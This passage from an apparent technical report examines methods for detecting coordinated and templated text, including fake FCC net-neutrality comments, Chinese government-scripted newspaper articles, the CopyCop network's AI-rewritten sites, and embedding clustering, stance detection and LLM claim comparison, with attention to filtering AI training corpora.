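| ask the commission | rescind | The Obama/Wheeler | plan | to control | the web |
| recommend the Federal Communications Commission | undo | Tom Wheeler's | plan | to control | the Internet |

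A larger sample shows that "control" is another slot, though an analyst with only these three comments would take it for part of the skeleton. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) lists "takeover" and "regulate" as alternatives, and counts 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 versions of one sentence. That is a minimum, because its two options for the main verb do not include "undo". Two such sentences in one letter would allow more than two million combinations.

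The longest run of fixed words in the Institute's version of the sentence is "you to", so a search for a fixed phrase, which works well on the Veldra template, would be useless. Kao succeeded by grouping by meaning first and recovering the wording afterwards.

Removing exact duplicates also made this campaign more prominent. The template produced about 6% of all the comments, but because no version appeared more than twice, it produced at least 650,000 of the 2,955,182 different texts, or 22%. A developer who removes only exact duplicates from a training corpus could likewise delete most of an honest form-letter campaign and keep nearly all of a disguised one. Removing near-duplicates would help, but it would catch only the versions that meet the similarity threshold.

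Kao called the comments fake largely because of their wording, but conceded that other explanations were possible and that someone should check the timing and the email addresses. The Technology Policy Institute checked email addresses and found about nine million comments from ten domains associated with a fake-email generator. Timestamps showed that these comments had arrived in large batches. More than 95% of them opposed the repeal, so there were suspicious comments on both sides.

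In May 2021, the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Broadband for America, an industry group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them. The Daily Beast reports that a 19-year-old student in California used automated software and invented identities to submit about 7.7 million others. Kao's template could therefore account for at most about 7% of the fake comments.

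Broadband for America's campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. According to Fortune (2021), these companies copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to join the campaign. One company used details stolen in a data breach. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but the New York attorney general's office criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role.

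Analysts disagreed about the comments that remained after they set the form letters aside. Kao read a random sample of 1,000 from the fewer than 800,000 unique comments and found only three that clearly favoured repeal. The Technology Policy Institute found that the unique comments in its sample generally favoured repeal. The two analyses separated form letters from unique comments in different ways, and the 25 phrases the Institute used to identify form letters may have missed some templates. Filtering templates out of a corpus could skew the remaining text towards either side, depending on how the developer defines a template.

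### Government scripts in Chinese newspapers

Chinese authorities order newspapers to print particular government-written articles, often from the state news agency Xinhua, and the newspapers reprint them with light changes. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls these articles "scripted propaganda". They are hard to distinguish from the agency stories that newspapers everywhere reprint by choice.

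*Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from Stanford University's centre on China's economy and institutions (SCCEI), describes how researchers separated scripted articles from ordinary syndicated material. They collected over 11 million articles published between 2012 and 2022 and grouped similar articles that appeared on the same day. They treated a group as scripted if it included articles from at least 10 of 46 newspapers. Syndicated material, such as weather and football reports, rarely spread that widely in one day. They then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives collected by the website China Digital Times.

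The directives make this study more convincing than most work on coordinated text, because they are direct evidence of an order. But they don't show how much the method misses. An article that officials sent to only five of the newspapers would fall below the cutoff, and nobody knows whether the leaked directives are typical of the rest. The method could also wrongly treat an article as ordered if ten editors independently chose the same Xinhua report on a major event.

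By this measure, scripted articles rose from 6.1% to 7.8% of all articles in Communist Party newspapers over the decade. The share on their front pages rose from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. Commercial newspapers printed scripts too, but SCCEI reports that their share rose from 2% to 4% in one place and from 4% to 6% in another. During major political meetings, scripts made up more than half of the articles in Party papers.

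Newspapers also changed the scripts less as the decade went on, copying a larger percentage of the sentences in each scripted article almost word for word. This makes recent scripts easier to detect, so part of the measured growth could come from better detection rather than more scripting. The large rise on front pages is harder to explain this way.

Many scripts do not read like propaganda. About 41% of articles on diplomacy were scripted, but so were about 10% of articles on crises and 4% of those on everyday living conditions. One scripted article was a factual report on heavy rain and disaster relief in May 2012. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak, before the lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January 2020, the 708 newspapers in a wider sample usually published fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, and nearly all were scripted. Matching against known scripts would catch such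 articles, which a filter for political slogans or a strident tone would miss.

The method needs a publication date and a fixed list of newspapers, and web corpora don't reliably supply either. But once researchers have identified the scripts, they can search any corpus for the wording. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 530,694 scripted articles to search AI training data.

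### CopyCop's rewritten articles

CopyCop is a Russian network of false news websites that uses language models to rewrite other outlets' articles. Because a model can produce a new text each time, the articles may have no fixed wording to recover. The security company Recorded Future linked them mainly through what the operators had failed to rewrite.

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) gives an example. On 16 May 2024, *The Epoch Times* published an article about a US senator's warning of a terrorist threat at the southern border. Within 24 hours, two CopyCop sites carried versions with different headlines and text. Both stored an image under the same long filename, which spelled out the original headline. Across the network, reused image filenames linked most of the new sites to older ones.

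Domain records supported the link. The operators registered nearly all of 120 new sites between 10 and 12 May 2024, just after Recorded Future first exposed the network on 9 May. At least eight further domains mirrored an existing CopyCop site, the *Boston Times*. Some headlines contained numbered "Special Report" labels, apparently left over from automated writing.

After their network was exposed, the operators set up new sites without the shared visitor-counting system that had helped investigators find the older ones. They also moved hosting from Russia to the United States and left fewer signs of AI in the text. An analyst who relied on any one of these traces would soon have lost track of the network.

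*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (Recorded Future, 2025) reports that the network added more than 300 sites in 2025 by September. The operators again registered sites in batches, including 35 American-themed sites registered on a single day and almost certainly hosted at one IP address. They also used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register clusters of French sites. Recorded Future identified two modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 model that the network was probably running on its own computers, where an AI company that monitors its own customers for misuse would not see the activity.

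Recorded Future says the sites are very likely run by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence and a Moscow research centre. Work by VIGINUM, Microsoft, Clemson University and others broadly supports this assessment.

Little of this evidence would reach a typical training corpus. Image filenames, for example, survive only in the raw archive. The numbered labels and the facts taken from the source article might survive in the text, but finding those facts requires comparing texts by meaning.

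### Shared phrases in recent political posts

Newer work tries to measure templates across whole channels rather than individual texts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, analysed 353,223 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. For each Telegram channel, they listed the 100 most frequent three-word phrases and calculated the Jaccard overlap with every other channel's list. The average is the channel's "rhetorical repetition" score:

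$$R_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}J(P_i,P_j)$$

Here n is the number of channels, Pᵢ is the list of phrases for channel i, and J is the Jaccard overlap. In posts about the war in Ukraine, the pro-Russian channel IntelSlava scored highest, at 0.077. Its closest match was DDGeopolitics, with an overlap of 0.12, so the two lists shared about 21 of 100 phrases.

The phrase-overlap score mostly measures shared subject matter. Among the most widely shared phrases was "president donald trump", which occurred 681 times across five channels. In posts about diplomacy over Ukraine, "rare earth minerals" was near the top. Any two outlets that cover the same negotiations will use these words. The score also fails across languages: Rybar, a prominent pro-Kremlin channel, scored near zero because it publishes in Russian.

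Antonakaki and Ioannidis combine this score with measures of vocabulary, timing and similarity of meaning. They had no labelled examples of synthetic or coordinated text, so they report no precision or recall, and they did not test whether a language model had written any of the posts. They offer the stability of the rankings across six news events as validation, but a score that responds to subject matter would be stable too. In one of those events, wartranslated had the highest combined score, although it is a channel that translates material from the front line and which they class as Ukrainian or Western-aligned. Removing names and comparing the channels with unconnected outlets that covered the same events would make the measure more useful.

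### Separating covert scripts from ordinary ones

Most templated text has an innocent explanation. Newspapers shorten news agency stories, companies send press releases, and campaigners supply letters for supporters to sign. The Technology Policy Institute found 325,498 comments from a fill-in-the-blanks letter that opposed the FCC's repeal. It pointed out that such comments are not necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed their own name. Recovering a template can show that texts share a source, but it can't show that anyone hid that source.

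The way copies vary can help distinguish ordinary reuse from an attempt to disguise a shared script. An editor who adapts an agency story usually cuts paragraphs or adds local details. Swapping "overturn" for "rescind" adds nothing for the reader, and a likely reason to do it a million times is to make the texts look independent. People who personalise a form letter tend to keep most of it and add a sentence of their own, whereas software that picks wording at random uses every option about equally often, which an analyst can check from the text alone. Texts with this even spread may still come from real people, however, if a campaign's website randomised the wording before they clicked "send".

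Mistakes in filling a template are stronger evidence of automation. The Benton Institute's *Millions of comments sent to FCC through bulk system* describes waves of comments from people who supposedly lived in "{STATE}", a placeholder nobody had replaced. Such errors can survive in a training corpus, but they show only that software assembled the text, and an honest mailing can contain them too.

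To show deception, investigators usually need evidence about the supposed authors and their instructions. A credited Xinhua story does not hide its origin, although readers may not know that the editor had to print it. A missing credit is weak evidence of deception, since newspapers often drop credits from ordinary agency copy. For form letters, the deciding question is whether the people named agreed to send them.

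Party lines are the hardest to judge. Politicians and their supporters often repeat phrases from a shared memo, sincerely and without payment, and most readers expect this. Comparing their wording with earlier debates could show whether the repetition is unusual, but not whether someone secretly paid for it. In the net neutrality case, the public didn't get an official account of who had paid until 2021, four years after the comments.

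## Grouping reworded text by meaning

When a language model rewrites an entire article, as in the CopyCop network, little fixed wording survives for a copy detector or template search to find. The rewritten versions still describe the same event, so a good embedding model should place them close together. An analyst can embed every text in a collection and cluster them with an algorithm, without first choosing which stories to look for.

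Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, grouped text by meaning across 4,076 news sites. They collected 29 million articles between January 2022 and July 2023 and produced 146,212 clusters. They call each cluster a news story, meaning a set of documents about the same event or issue. A story in this sense is broader than a narrative because it can include both a claim and its denial.

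The clustering itself needs only the text, so it could run on a pretraining corpus. Deduplication should also interfere with clustering less than with copy detection, because removing near-copies leaves the rewordings in place.

### From article to embedding

Suppose one of the sites publishes a long article about hospital budgets, and one paragraph repeats the claim that Veldra sends patient records abroad. The system strips out menus, headers and footers, then cuts each paragraph into passages of at most 100 words without breaking sentences. Each passage gets its own embedding, whereas a single embedding of the whole article would mostly reflect the budgets. The 29 million articles produced 428 million passages, or about 15 each.

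Hanley and colleagues adapted a public embedding model, e5-base-v2, to news. They ran each training passage through the model twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. They trained the model to produce similar embeddings for the two runs and dissimilar embeddings for different passages. This training needs no human labels, so an analyst could repeat it on any collection.

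### Clustering with DP-Means

K-means, the standard clustering algorithm, makes the analyst fix the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many stories thousands of sites will publish. Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, replaced that number with a distance limit, λ. Their algorithm, DP-Means, works as follows:

1. Put all the passages in one cluster and average their embeddings to get its centre.
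2. For each passage, find the nearest centre. If the squared distance to it is more than λ, open a new cluster with that passage as its centre. Otherwise, assign the passage to the nearest cluster.
3. Recalculate every centre as the average of its members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The algorithm tries to minimise

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in c}\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2+\lambda k$$

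where k is the number of clusters and μ_c is the centre of cluster c. The first part adds up how far the passages lie from their centres, and the second charges a fee of λ for every cluster. Kulis and Jordan proved that a full round of steps never raises the total, so the algorithm always settles. It may settle on a grouping that is not the best one, however, and the result depends on the order in which it processes the passages.

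Hanley and colleagues measure cosine similarity instead of distance. Straub, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Small-Variance Nonparametric Clustering on the Hypersphere*, worked out that version for computer vision. If s is the similarity threshold, the algorithm maximises

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in c}\cos(x,\mu_c)-(1-s)k$$

With a threshold of 0.50, each cluster subtracts 0.5 from the total. A passage that starts its own cluster has a cosine of 1 with the new centre, so it adds a net 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Starting a cluster therefore adds more than joining an existing one whenever the passage's cosine with every existing centre is below 0.5, meaning it is more than 60 degrees from each of them.

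The 2025 system uses a faster variant by Dinari and colleagues. It compares every passage with the existing centres, then opens a new cluster only for the passage furthest from all of them. This allows many processors to share the comparisons and creates fewer needless clusters. Processing the whole collection took the equivalent of 12 days on one Nvidia A100 chip, though a full training corpus is much larger.

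Two earlier systems led to this design. In *Happenstance*, Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2022) embedded each sentence of 2,683 articles about Ukraine from ten pro-Russian sites. They used the UMAP algorithm to reduce each embedding from 768 numbers to five, then used a second algorithm, HDBSCAN, to group sentences that lay close together. HDBSCAN found 1,056 clusters and left 33.7% of the sentences unassigned.

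That approach was too slow for the next project, *Specious Sites* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023), which followed 1,334 unreliable news sites and aimed to update the clusters daily. Together, the sites produced about 100,000 new passages a day. The researchers switched to DP-Means and 100-word passages, and found 52,036 narratives. The 2025 system added reliable and mixed-reliability sites. Such a wide range of outlets often covers the same story from opposing sides, so the researchers also added stance detection.

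### Filtering and labelling the clusters

After clustering, the system drops every cluster in which a single site supplied at least half of the passages. These clusters often contain page headers or author biographies. The filter needs only each page's web address, so it would work on a pretraining corpus, but it could also delete some campaigns. If a contractor posted the Veldra claim from 1,000 accounts on Reddit, all the posts would share one domain and the filter would drop the cluster. The same would happen if one site published most of the versions and a few smaller sites published the rest.

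The system then finds keywords for each remaining cluster using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs in a cluster than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(w,C)=\log_2\frac{P(w,C)}{P(w)\,P(C)}$$

Suppose a cluster holds 0.1% of all the words in the collection but half of all the uses of "Veldra". The ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500, so the word scores log₂ 500, or about 9.0. If 1% of the uses of "patient" are in the cluster, that word scores 3.3. A word spread evenly over the collection scores 0. Hanley and colleagues add 1 to every count to keep words that occur only once or twice from topping the list. Finally, a small language model, Llama 3.1, writes a summary of the passages.

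### How a claim and its rebuttal end up together

The table applies the imaginary two-number model to the Veldra texts. The light edit and the template variant have the same numbers as the original, and the rebuttal and the nurse's post have invented numbers of their own. The last two columns show the clusters that the faster version of DP-Means produces at two thresholds.

| Text | Embedding | Cosine with the original | Cluster at 0.50 | Cluster at 0.95 |
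|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, light edit, template variant | (3, 4) | 1.00 | A | A |
| Paraphrase | (4, 3) | 0.96 | A | B |
| Rebuttal | (5, 12) | 0.97 | A | A |
| Nurse's post | (12, 5) | 0.86 | A | B |
| Soup recipe | (4, −3) | 0.00 | C | C |

At a threshold of 0.50, the algorithm removes the soup recipe and groups all the texts about Veldra together. Raising the threshold to 0.95 still leaves the rebuttal grouped with the original claim, and it moves the paraphrase of that claim into a separate group with the nurse's post.

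Real embedding models can treat a sentence and its negation as similar in meaning, because they learn what words mean from the words around them and the two sentences share nearly all their words. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a test that used a headline about a polar bear study that might help fight obesity, a reworded version and a negated one. The reworded version should have scored much closer to the headline than the negated one, but with most of the models it did not. The problem may be milder in practice, because both examples use single sentences and a 100-word passage about what the auditors found would contain more wording of its own.

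Clustering sometimes separates opposing messages on its own. The 2023 system put passages about regulators authorising COVID-19 vaccines for children in one cluster, and passages saying that the vaccines' harms outweighed the risks of the disease in another. But these passages also differ in topic, since the first group is about approval and the second is about medical risk. A direct rebuttal shares its topic with the claim it disputes, so clustering may not separate the two.

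### What stance detection repairs

A stance detector takes a passage and a target, and decides whether the passage is for, against or neutral towards the target. In *TATA*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) give the example "I think Abraham Lincoln would make a good President", which is for Lincoln and neutral towards fruit. Their model combines two kinds of embedding, one that places passages on the same topic close together and one that groups passages by stance, whatever their topic. The stance embedding helps the model judge targets that were not in its training data.

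The 2025 system takes its targets from each cluster's keywords. If the target is "Veldra", the detector should label the original claim and its three variants "against" and the rebuttal "neutral" or "for". An analyst could then filter out the rebuttal by keeping only the "against" passages.

However, the system considers only the top 5,000 nouns in the whole collection as targets, so it would ignore Veldra unless the name was already common. It would also label the nurse's post "against" and so leave it grouped with the campaign's posts. Stance towards a target also differs from agreement with a claim. A reviewer who wrote that Veldra is slow and overpriced but keeps all its records in the hospital would be against Veldra while denying the campaign's claim.

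Some errors come from the detector itself. After further training, it reached an F1 score of 0.781 on unfamiliar topics and 0.849 on a set of news articles. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If precision and recall are both 78%, F1 is 0.78. The system judged 96.3 million pairs of passages and targets, so a similar error rate would mean millions of errors. The system also treats "Zelensky", "Zelenskyy" and "Zelenskiy" as three different targets, which splits the evidence about one man.

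These errors matter less when an analyst compares large groups. The system labeled 31.9% of the unreliable sites' articles as against Ukraine, compared with 12.9% of the reliable sites' articles. Random errors are unlikely to create such a wide gap, but an analyst should still read a passage before accepting its label.

### Why the two accuracy figures differ

For the clustering, Hanley and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.793 near the 0.50 threshold and an estimated precision of 99.3%. These results look hard to reconcile.

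The F1 score comes from SemEval-2022 Task 8, a set of article pairs that people had graded for similarity. It measures how well the model identified pairs that covered the same story, and it falls when the model matches unrelated articles or misses real matches. The researchers picked the threshold that did best on this same dataset, so the score is probably slightly too high.

The precision estimate comes from a check of 30 random clusters, with up to 500 passages from each and 14,293 in all. A passage counted as correct if it fitted the cluster's summary, its keywords and the other passages. Precision doesn't measure how many passages that belonged in a cluster ended up elsewhere. If the algorithm split the passages making the Veldra claim equally among ten clusters that held nothing else, precision would be 100%, but an analyst who opened one cluster would see only a tenth of the campaign.

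The precision test is also lenient, because the summary and keywords come from the cluster under inspection. A cluster about UFO sightings scored 100%, and one about blindness and eyesight scored 99.4%, though people make many different claims about both subjects. The result shows that clusters rarely contain stray passages, but not that each cluster contains a single narrative.

The F1 score also doesn't measure how well the system finds narratives. *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2025) uses the same dataset and quotes its instruction to ignore "style, framing, and tone". Graders following that instruction would probably mark a claim and its rebuttal as the same story. A model that separated them would score lower, so tuning a system on this dataset teaches it to group them together.

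### How the threshold splits and merges narratives

A low similarity threshold merges separate stories, and a high one splits a single story into pieces. In sample pairs from Hanley and colleagues' 2025 data, a passage about Europe's energy crisis matches one about a Finnish power plant at a similarity of 0.35. At 0.50, the threshold they chose, a fatal crash between a Tesla and a fire engine matches a different Tesla crash that killed a motorcyclist. Passages in the same cluster can be less alike than these pairs because each is compared with the cluster's centre rather than with the other passages. At a threshold of 0.50, two passages can each lie 60 degrees from the centre on opposite sides, which puts them 120 degrees apart.

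Some of the largest clusters seem to cover whole topics rather than single stories. One contains 52,362 articles from reliable sites and has the keywords "half", "halftime", "minute", "goal" and "possession", which would fit almost any football report. Another contains 62,911 articles, with Ron DeSantis's name, state and office as its top keywords. The researchers say that DeSantis entering the presidential race and Nikki Haley passing him in the polls should count as separate stories, but a cluster of this size very likely includes both. A few hundred articles from an influence campaign would be hard to notice inside it.

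A threshold can also work well on average but badly for the narrative being studied. In the 2022 study, Hanley and colleagues matched Reddit comments to topics from Russian state media and checked 20 of the topics by hand. At a threshold of 0.4, precision was 92.6% overall but only 24% for the topic of biological laboratories, because the matches included comments about a Russian vaccine. At 0.6, precision rose to 98.3% overall and 69.2% for that topic.

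At that stricter setting, 39.6% of comments on the forum r/Russia matched a state-media topic, compared with 8.86% on r/politics. The topic with the most matches was Western media and journalism, which people can discuss from any point of view, so a match does not mean that a comment repeated Russian propaganda.

As with VIGINUM's method, the best threshold depends on the embedding model. F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.60 with the 2023 system's model and near 0.50 with the 2025 system's.

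Hanley and Durumeric's newer method groups articles at three levels of detail, using a separate threshold for each instead of a single one, and an analyst can move between levels. They trained a model to represent each article as 768 numbers, of which the first 192 capture the broad theme, the first 384 capture the topic, and all 768 capture the particular story. On the SemEval data, the method reached an F1 of 0.795 for stories, compared with 0.608 for BERTopic, a popular tool that combines UMAP and HDBSCAN. The training data covered 54 languages and included articles that GPT-4o had translated or rewritten in a new style, so the method should work on AI rewrites that copy detectors miss.

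A narrative may not fit neatly into any of the three levels, though. The claim that officials hide the dangers of AI could appear in reports about a hospital, a school and a court. Clustering by story would put these reports in three separate clusters. Clustering by theme might group them together, but would also include much other writing about AI and government.

### Filtering for manipulation before clustering

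In *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026) checked posts for manipulation before clustering them. They collected 1,255,895 posts about German politics from X, Reddit and Telegram, many of them from the weeks before the federal election of February 2025. They used a language model, Qwen3.5, to check each post. Their prompt described known campaigns, including Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that cloned news websites, and instructed the model not to flag ordinary political criticism.

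The researchers then prompted an embedding model to represent the "manipulative intent" of each flagged post rather than its topic. They used UMAP and HDBSCAN to group the posts into 41 clusters, and a larger version of Qwen3.5 to write a sentence describing each cluster's narrative. The narrative of the largest cluster, with 15,379 posts, is that the German government deliberately endangers children by letting in violent migrants and covering up their crimes.

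An analyst learns far more from a sentence like this than from the keywords "desantis, ron, florida". But the researchers had instructed the model to name a claim, an enemy and a manipulative angle, so it might have produced all three even for a cluster of sincere complaints. The number of narratives also depends on the settings. HDBSCAN found 118 clusters when the minimum cluster size was 100 posts and 24 when it was 1,000. Schneider and colleagues chose a minimum of 400 because it left the fewest posts unassigned (29.7%) while keeping the narratives reasonably distinct.

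To test the filter, one person judged 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts without seeing the model's answers. The filter had a precision of 66%, a recall of 92% and an F1 of 0.77. The recall figure is misleading because half of the sample was flagged, and the real share was probably much smaller. The reported figures imply that the model missed about six manipulative posts among the 100 unflagged ones. If it flagged a tenth of the full collection, a share that Schneider and colleagues mention when planning the clustering, those misses would count nine times as heavily and recall would be about 55%. The researchers also replaced borderline posts with clearer ones, which made the test easier.

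One of the filter's false alarms was a post by someone who would vote for a party only if it promised "remigration", a far-right slogan for sending immigrants back. Schneider and colleagues expect HDBSCAN to discard such false alarms as noise, but they did not test this. HDBSCAN seems unlikely to discard those that express popular opinions, since posts by thousands of voters who sincerely share a complaint would also form a dense cluster.

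The model used one clue that clustering by meaning would miss, a web address. It recognised rtde.media as an outlet for the Russian broadcaster RT, although its instructions did not mention the site. A filter of this kind could use the web addresses in a pretraining corpus in the same way.

*TeleTwin* (2026) tested whether posts with similar meanings can reveal a coordinated campaign, using a simulation of Telegram in which the researchers knew which channels belonged to the campaign. When those channels paraphrased their messages, a detector based on meaning ranked a campaign channel above an ordinary one only 61% of the time in one run and 59% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. This was partly because each campaign channel hid its four daily campaign posts among about 45 unrelated ones. Unrelated posts should be less of a problem when clustering single passages, because they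 would go into other clusters.

In each run, 15 ordinary channels saw the campaign's claims and restated them in their own words, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of those channels. A better embedding model would not prevent these false positives, because the posts did carry the campaign's narrative and the model would only match them more reliably.

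## Checking whether two documents make the same claim

Clustering can leave a claim and its rebuttal in the same group, and a stance label does not show whether two articles agree about what happened. A more direct approach is to give a language model two documents and ask whether they make the same claims. Comparing every pair this way would be expensive, so Waight and colleagues use cheaper models to discard unlikely pairs and OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the rest.

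They tested the method on the false story that Ukraine had been running a biological weapons programme with American money. Russia's defence ministry made this claim on 6 March 2022, ten days after the full-scale invasion began. The United States did support biological research in Ukraine, but to improve safety and prevent the misuse of dangerous material. Russian officials later also claimed that the laboratories were developing pathogens to target particular ethnic groups, and that President Biden's son Hunter had secured the funding.

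The researchers collected 692,560 articles that 45 news sites published between January and April 2022. The sites were 4 Russian state outlets, 12 Ukrainian outlets, 18 popular American ones and 11 American sites that earlier research had listed as sources of fake news. Only 3,491 of the articles mentioned both Ukraine and a word such as "biolab" or "pathogen". Those articles form 6,091,795 pairs (3,491 × 3,490 / 2).

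### Turning an article into a list of claims

GPT-4o first summarises each article in seven to ten English sentences. Two further prompts turn the summary into a list of subjects (people, places, objects and events) and a list of claims, including claims about causes and about what ought to happen. A Ukrainian news report and an American blog post then have the same form, so the later steps can compare their content. This step cost less than two cents per article, or $62 in total.

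For the original Veldra text, the subjects would be Veldra, the hospitals, the patient records and the health ministry. The claims would be that Veldra secretly sends the records abroad and that the ministry has known since March. The lists for the paraphrase would be nearly the same. The rebuttal's claims would instead be that anonymous posters accuse Veldra and that auditors found no transfers.

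Any mistake at this stage carries forward, because the later steps never use the full article. A summary of a long article on hospital budgets might omit its one paragraph about Veldra. A model can also list claims that the text doesn't make. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), a human annotator found that 87% to 89% of the claims a model extracted from tweets were actually in them. Waight and colleagues measured errors in the later steps but not in the lists.

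### Discarding unlikely pairs

The first filter computes an embedding for each summary and drops every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.7, which left 392,320 pairs. This takes little compute because the model processes each summary only once. The second filter is a cross-encoder, a model that processes two summaries together and produces a similarity score. Cross-encoders are usually more accurate, but they have to run once for every pair, which would be slow for all six million original pairs. Keeping only pairs that scored above 0.5 left 64,677, about 1% of the original number.

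GPT-4o cost about 0.38 cents per comparison. Judging every pair would have cost an estimated $23,148, while judging the remaining ones cost about $250.

### Judging a pair

For each remaining pair, GPT-4o receives the two lists of subjects and answers whether the texts discuss "the vast majority of the same people, places, objects, and events". If it answers yes, it receives the two lists of claims and a similar question, and the pair counts as a match if the second answer is also yes.

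The original Veldra text and the paraphrase should pass both questions, and so should the nurse's post. The rebuttal should fail the second question, but it might pass because the prompt is about which claims the texts discuss rather than which they assert.

The words "vast majority" are also a problem when a long article repeats the campaign's claim in one paragraph, since most of the article's subjects and claims will be unrelated to it. Cutting articles into passages, as Hanley and colleagues do, would help, but with 15 passages per article it would create about 225 times as many pairs to compare.

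Without further training, GPT-4o accepted too many pairs. In one false match, both articles covered Joe Biden's statements about how the United States would respond if Russia used nuclear or other such weapons. One article appeared before a NATO summit and the other described what he said after it, so the human coders treated them as reports of different events. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on 161 matching and 451 non-matching pairs. They chose difficult examples, which at least one of the compared methods had labelled a match. The fine-tuned model accepted 4,204 pairs, down from 18,138.

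A prompt in *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) applies the stricter rule to news about US economic policy. Statements by the same person on different dates count as separate events unless the articles describe them as the same one. This makes sense for counting events, but an analyst following a campaign that repeats one accusation for months would want to link the repeated statements.

### Measuring recall when matches are rare

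Precision was fairly easy to measure. Research assistants read a random sample of the pairs each method had accepted and voted on whether they matched. Recall was harder to measure because it depends on the matches a method missed. The fine-tuned model classified only 0.07% of the six million pairs as matches, and at that rate someone would need to read about 1,450 random pairs to find one.

Waight and colleagues instead had people read the most promising pairs first:

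1. They picked 250 Russian state media articles at random.
2. For each one, they ranked articles that other outlets had published within a five-day window by their similarity to it. They used two rankings, one based on shared vocabulary and one on embeddings, and usually chose between them at random so as not to favour methods that work in the same way.
3. Research assistants read down each list, marking pairs that made the same claim about the same event. They stopped after five pairs in a row that did not even share a subject.

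The assistants read 1,631 of the 478,514 possible pairs and found 121 matches, which the researchers used to set the filters' thresholds and refine the prompts. One researcher then repeated the procedure for 92 articles and found 47 more matches. The researchers held these back to test the finished method.

The filters kept 116 of the 121 tuning pairs, but GPT-4o accepted only 78 of the 121 without fine-tuning and 52 with it. Better filters would therefore improve recall only slightly unless the final judgement also improved.

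True recall is probably lower than these tests suggest. A match with unusual wording would rank below the point in the list where the assistants stopped, so missing it wouldn't lower any method's measured recall. For the same reason, matches are probably more common than 0.07%. If 79% of the fine-tuned model's 4,204 pairs are correct, and those correct pairs are 49% of all matches (the scores in the table below), there are about 6,800 matches, or 0.11% of pairs. The same calculation for the model without fine-tuning gives about 10,200. These figures are rough, since the two estimates should agree.

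### How the methods compare

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word overlap | 52.7% | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 0.11 | 2,114 |
| Topic model | 10.0% | 27.7% (13 of 47) | 0.15 | 34,210 |
| Relation extraction | 10.5% | 34.0% (16 of 47) | 0.16 | 17,797 |
| Embeddings alone | 29.6% | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 0.36 | 22,036 |
| Claim comparison, no fine-tuning | 37.0% | 66.0% (31 of 47) | 0.47 | 18,138 |
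| Claim comparison, fine-tuned | 78.8% | 48.9% (23 of 47) | 0.60 | 4,204 |

The five-word overlap method counted two articles as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. This threshold is loose, but the method still missed 44 of the 47 known matches because journalists seldom copy one another's wording without a licence. The topic model described each article as a mixture of 30 topics and matched articles with the same main topics, but nine in ten of its matches were wrong.

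Relation extraction used Relatio, a tool that reduces sentences to statements of who does what to whom. Its low precision is partly due to the chosen threshold. A stricter setting raised precision to 47% but cut recall to 13%. "Embeddings alone" is the claim-comparison method without the final judgement. The summaries still pass through both filters, but the second has a higher threshold.

The fine-tuned model found only two more of the held-out matches than embeddings alone, which could easily be chance. With 47 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 35% to 63%. Its precision was clearly better, at 79% against 30%. This would save much time for an analyst who has to read every match, but an analyst who must not miss any might prefer the version without fine-tuning.

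All these scores come from one news story. The researchers warn that their method may be too closely fitted to it, and that anyone studying another subject would need new training examples. They also say that newer topic models that use embeddings, such as those of Hanley and colleagues, might do much better than the one they tested.

### What American sites shared with Russian state media

Waight and colleagues used the fine-tuned method to see which American sites published the same claims as Russian state media. It matched 52 of 369 articles (14%) from the low-quality sites and 37 of 683 (5%) from popular mainstream sites to a Russian state article. Five-word overlap, which detects copied text, found no matches between the mainstream sites and Russian state media.

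The low-quality sites also shared more with other American outlets, so part of the difference arises because they reuse other outlets' reporting more in general. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mainstream sites shared more with Ukrainian outlets than the low-quality sites did.

One match from 23 April 2022 paired an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik with one on Infowars, an American conspiracy site. In different words, both reported a Russian general's false claim that the United States was planning to accuse Russia of using weapons of mass destruction in Ukraine. The general had made the claim at a briefing that any outlet could report, so Infowars could have picked it up without copying Sputnik.

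### When honest outlets report the same event

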